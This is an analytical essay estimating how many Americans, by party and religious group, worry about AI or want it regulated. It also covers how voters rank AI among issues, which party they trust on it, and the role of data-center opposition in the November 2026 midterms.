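The best figures on religion come from the Religious Landscape Study, for which Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 36,908 adults between July 2023 and March 2024. Pew found that 23% of adults are evangelical Protestants and 19% are Catholics. The country had about 262 million adults, according to Christianity Daily's *Religious ‘Nones’ Likely to Overtake Protestants Among Young People, Pew Finds*, so each percentage point is about 2.6 million people.

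The political figures are rougher. Republicans and people who lean Republican were 41% of registered voters in Fox News' December 2025 poll, and the estimates here assume that they are the same share of all adults. About 58% of Republicans in Fox's September 2026 poll identified as MAGA, which makes MAGA Republicans about 24% of voters. PRRI interviewed 22,111 adults in 2025 and classified 11% as adherents of Christian nationalism and another 21% as sympathizers.

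| Group | Share of adults | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 41% | 107 million |
| Supporters of Christian nationalism | 32% | 84 million |
| MAGA Republicans | 24% | 62 million |
| Evangelical Protestants | 23% | 60 million |
| Catholics | 19% | 50 million |

These shares add up to 139% because many people belong to more than one group. About 49% of adults, or 128 million people, are evangelical, Republican or both. Evangelicals are 23% of adults and Republicans are 41%, but about 36% of Republicans are evangelical. That puts about 15% of adults, or some 39 million people, in both groups, and counting them only once gives 23% + 41% − 15% = 49%. This calculation implies that 64% of evangelicals are Republican, the same share that Lifeway found among self-described evangelicals in 2017.

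Christian nationalists also overlap with the other groups. PRRI found that 56% of Republicans and 67% of white evangelical Protestants support Christian nationalism, compared with 17% of Democrats. A campaigner who added "84 million Christian nationalists" to the Republican base would mostly be counting the same people twice.

### From worry to a halt

To estimate how many people in a group hold some view, multiply the number of adults by the group's share of adults (*g*) and by the share of the group who hold the view (*v*). Both shares come from samples, so both add error. If their margins are $m_g$ and $m_v$, the margin on the product is approximately

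$$m = g v \sqrt{\left(\frac{m_g}{g}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{m_v}{v}\right)^2}$$

Republicans who prefer a ban to standards make up an estimated 7.4% of adults (±2.9 points), or 19 million people, with a range from 12 million to 27 million. This estimate multiplies the Republican share of adults, 41% (±3 points), by AIPI's figure for the share of Republicans who prefer a ban, 18% (±7 points). Nearly all the uncertainty comes from AIPI's small sample of Republicans.

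The table does the same for two milder views, worry about AI and support for rules. The first uses the 84% of Republicans who told University of Wisconsin researchers that AI is at least somewhat risky for society, with an assumed margin of ±3 points. The second uses the 62% who told AIPI they preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review.

| View | Republicans and leaners | Evangelicals | Catholics |
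|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 90 million (83 to 98) | 19 million agreed strongly in 2023 that it may risk humanity's future | No recent figure |
| Want required government review | 67 million (58 to 76) | No published figure | No recent figure |
| Prefer a ban to standards | 19 million (12 to 27) | No published figure | No published figure |

The first step depends heavily on what counts as worry. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about AI. That would make 54 million worried Republicans, fewer than the number who want AI review to be required. Some people evidently want AI reviewed without being especially worried about it.

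Most of the evangelical column is empty because pollsters haven't published separate results for evangelicals. There is no evidence that evangelicals think like Republicans in general, so the column doesn't use Republican percentages, which would give 37 million for required review and 11 million for a ban. The 19 million in the first row is also uncertain, because it was calculated by applying Reuters' 32%, from an Ipsos sample, to evangelicals as Pew defines them.

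The nearest thing to a measure of Catholics' worry about AI is a Fox News poll from April 2026, in which 52% of Catholic voters viewed AI favorably. At most 48% viewed it unfavorably, or about 24 million people if Catholics who aren't registered to vote hold the same views. Among MAGA Republicans, 57% viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of all voters. Neither group looks like the natural core of a movement against AI, although an unfavorable view of AI isn't the same as worry about its dangers.

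All of these numbers describe adults, many of whom don't vote. Someone who has barely thought about the issue also counts the same as someone who thinks about it every day.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In the second half of 2026, between 2% and 35% of voters said AI mattered to them, depending on how many issues they could choose. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters the same month to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports October polls by AP-NORC and Gallup that let people rate many issues as important.

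| Poll | Question | AI | A higher-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | Biggest issue facing the country | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew Research Center, July | The one issue candidates should discuss | Under 4% | Cost of living, 15% |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centers) | Iran war, 47% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

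When a question allows only one answer, only the few people for whom AI outweighs everything else choose it. If Republicans named AI as often as other voters did in the July poll, about 2 million of them would put it first. Many more people would include AI in a list of things that matter, according to the AP-NORC poll. AI comes well below the cost of living on both kinds of question.

Politicians may not be able to ignore an issue just because few voters rank it highly. In the July survey, abortion and gun rights were each a top-two issue for just 2% of voters, compared with 4% for AI, yet few Republican candidates would think it safe to change sides on guns. Abortion and guns, though, have organized voters who know each candidate's record. AI has only recently gained anything similar, and in September nearly a third of Republicans weren't sure whether Trump put innovation or safety first.

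AI looks far more important in polls that ask only about AI. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs, but they didn't have to rank such a plan against anything else.

Voters in battleground districts widely support regulating AI, but few consider it the top priority for Congress. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts wanted regulatory guardrails in January, while 8% wanted no regulation. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that 1% of likely voters in battleground districts named AI as the top priority for Congress in May. The two polls may have covered different districts, but that could hardly explain a gap of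 80 points.

Republicans may give AI a lower priority than these totals suggest, because Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October survey (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). No pollster appears to have published how evangelicals, Catholics or other religious groups rank AI.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls taken in September 2026 gave different results on which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll where Republicans were ahead. They trailed by 7 points on both the economy and immigration.

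About two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. AI was one of the Republicans' weaker issues in that poll. They trailed by 13 points on it, compared with 6 on the economy and 3 on immigration.

Democrats had about the same support in both polls, so the polls differ almost entirely on Republican support. Republicans may have lost some voters in the second half of September, after Trump called the AI companies' warnings a hoax. Or the two pollsters may have treated undecided people differently. Quinnipiac recorded 29% who chose neither party, while the New York Times/Siena figures leave only 18%. Someone who slightly prefers Republicans on AI could count as choosing them in one poll and as "no difference" in the other.

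Many voters have no firm view about the parties on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

Rothschild suggests that Republicans could gain a little if AI became more important to voters. That seems doubtful on these figures, since a two-point lead can vanish by the next poll. Most Republican voters still preferred their own party on AI when Fox News polled them in April, which matters more to Republican leaders. A Republican who is unhappy with Trump's AI policy but expects Democrats to do worse is unlikely to switch parties over it.

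### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. AI was an issue in many races, mostly because of data centers. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million from AI interests. Andrews's ads called the senator "Data Center Darline." Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

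The most useful evidence on conservatives is from the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Most people who opposed having one in their community voted Democratic. But self-identified Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, even though most of them also opposed a local data center. If 90% of Republicans voted for their party and just over half opposed a local data center, at least 40% did both.

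Commentators disagree about how much the issue affected the result. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Trump's party for his support of data centers. Reason is a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate their unpopularity. It also reports the main evidence against this view, which is that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with little to attack. Campaigns may also have used the issue more in races that were already hard to win.

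An NBC News poll in October found that 3% of voters considered data centers the country's most important issue. Reason responds that people mostly dislike data centers for raising electricity prices, so polls count some of that anger as concern about the cost of living. That's plausible, but it makes the midterms weaker evidence about AI itself, because a voter who wants a lower electricity bill may have no opinion on superintelligence.

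Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication, or 87%, as AI "boosters". It doesn't report how many of the Republicans who won were boosters, so the figure doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose. If 80% of House Republicans in close races were boosters, one would expect 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if their records on AI made no difference. For the Senate, Newsweek describes two boosters out of five defeated Republicans as 60%, but two out of five is 40%.

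One of the 13 was Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, whom Trump had endorsed. His opponent, Paige Cognetti, ran an ad comparing data centers to the big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Cognetti, a Democrat, evidently thought the issue would help her in a competitive district. The race can't show that it decided the result, since Republicans lost many seats that night for other reasons.

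Those reasons were powerful. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), found that most were exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues hurt his party. In another exit poll, paid for by the environmental group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, and a party can have a large advantage on an issue without gaining many votes from it.

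Local ballot measures are a better test of opinion on data centers, because people can vote on them without voting for or against a party. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centers, in places from California to Kansas and North Dakota, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Measures get onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results don't represent the whole country. Still, some conservatives who would never vote for a Democrat because of this issue presumably voted for the limits.

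None of this measures whether voters wanted AI companies regulated or superintelligence stopped. When pollsters at the University of Massachusetts asked people why they opposed local data centers, 28% cited the environment and 15% cited their quality of life.

### Why fewer people switch than say they will

Pollsters often ask whether a candidate's position on AI would make people more or less likely to vote for that candidate, as the Institute for Family Studies did in its red-state survey. Others ask which candidates people prefer, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Far fewer people will change their vote over AI than such answers suggest, for several reasons.

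Many of the 71% had already chosen a candidate they agree with. A Republican can't lose the vote of a Democrat who wasn't going to support them anyway, even if that Democrat says the Republican's AI policy makes their support less likely. The question also isolates one issue, while people vote for candidates who have positions on many. In Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*, about 58% of adults say they usually weigh several issues together.

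Answering the poll question commits a voter to nothing, but switching parties means accepting the other party's views on immigration, abortion and everything else. Switching seems to be rare even among voters unhappy with their party. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) looked at the roughly one quarter of Trump's 2024 voters who now had an unfavorable view of the Republican Party. A month before the midterms, 49% of them still backed Republican House candidates, 25% weren't sure, 14% preferred another candidate, and 12%, or about 3% of everyone who had voted for Trump, backed Democrats.

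These figures help estimate how many votes a candidate might lose by taking an unpopular position. Kiley and colleagues found that 44% of Republican voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 14% like them. If 12% of that 44% switched to the Democrat, the Republican would lose about 5% of Republican voters. In a district where Republicans are half the electorate, this would move about 2.6 points from the Republican to the Democrat, changing the margin by about 5 points.

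Five points would decide a close race, so Republican candidates have some reason to worry, but the estimate is probably too high. The 12% comes from people who dislike the whole party, and someone who dislikes only its position on data centers has less reason to leave. The party's position on stricter AI rules or a halt would presumably have an even smaller effect, because those issues are less visible to voters than a data center and its effect on their bills.

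Republicans may lose more votes to people staying home than to people voting for the opponent. Just 36% of the disaffected Trump voters thought the outcome in November really mattered, compared with 65% of Harris voters who disliked the Democratic Party. Each Republican who stays home hurts the candidate half as much as one who switches, because a switch also gives the opponent a vote.

Republicans who want stricter AI rules could most easily punish a candidate in a primary, where they can choose another Republican. The little evidence from primaries doesn't suggest that many have done so, since the industry-backed fund Leading the Future had supported several winners of Republican primaries by May. No exit poll of a Republican primary appears to have included a question about AI, so voters may have approved of the winners' positions on it or not known what they were.
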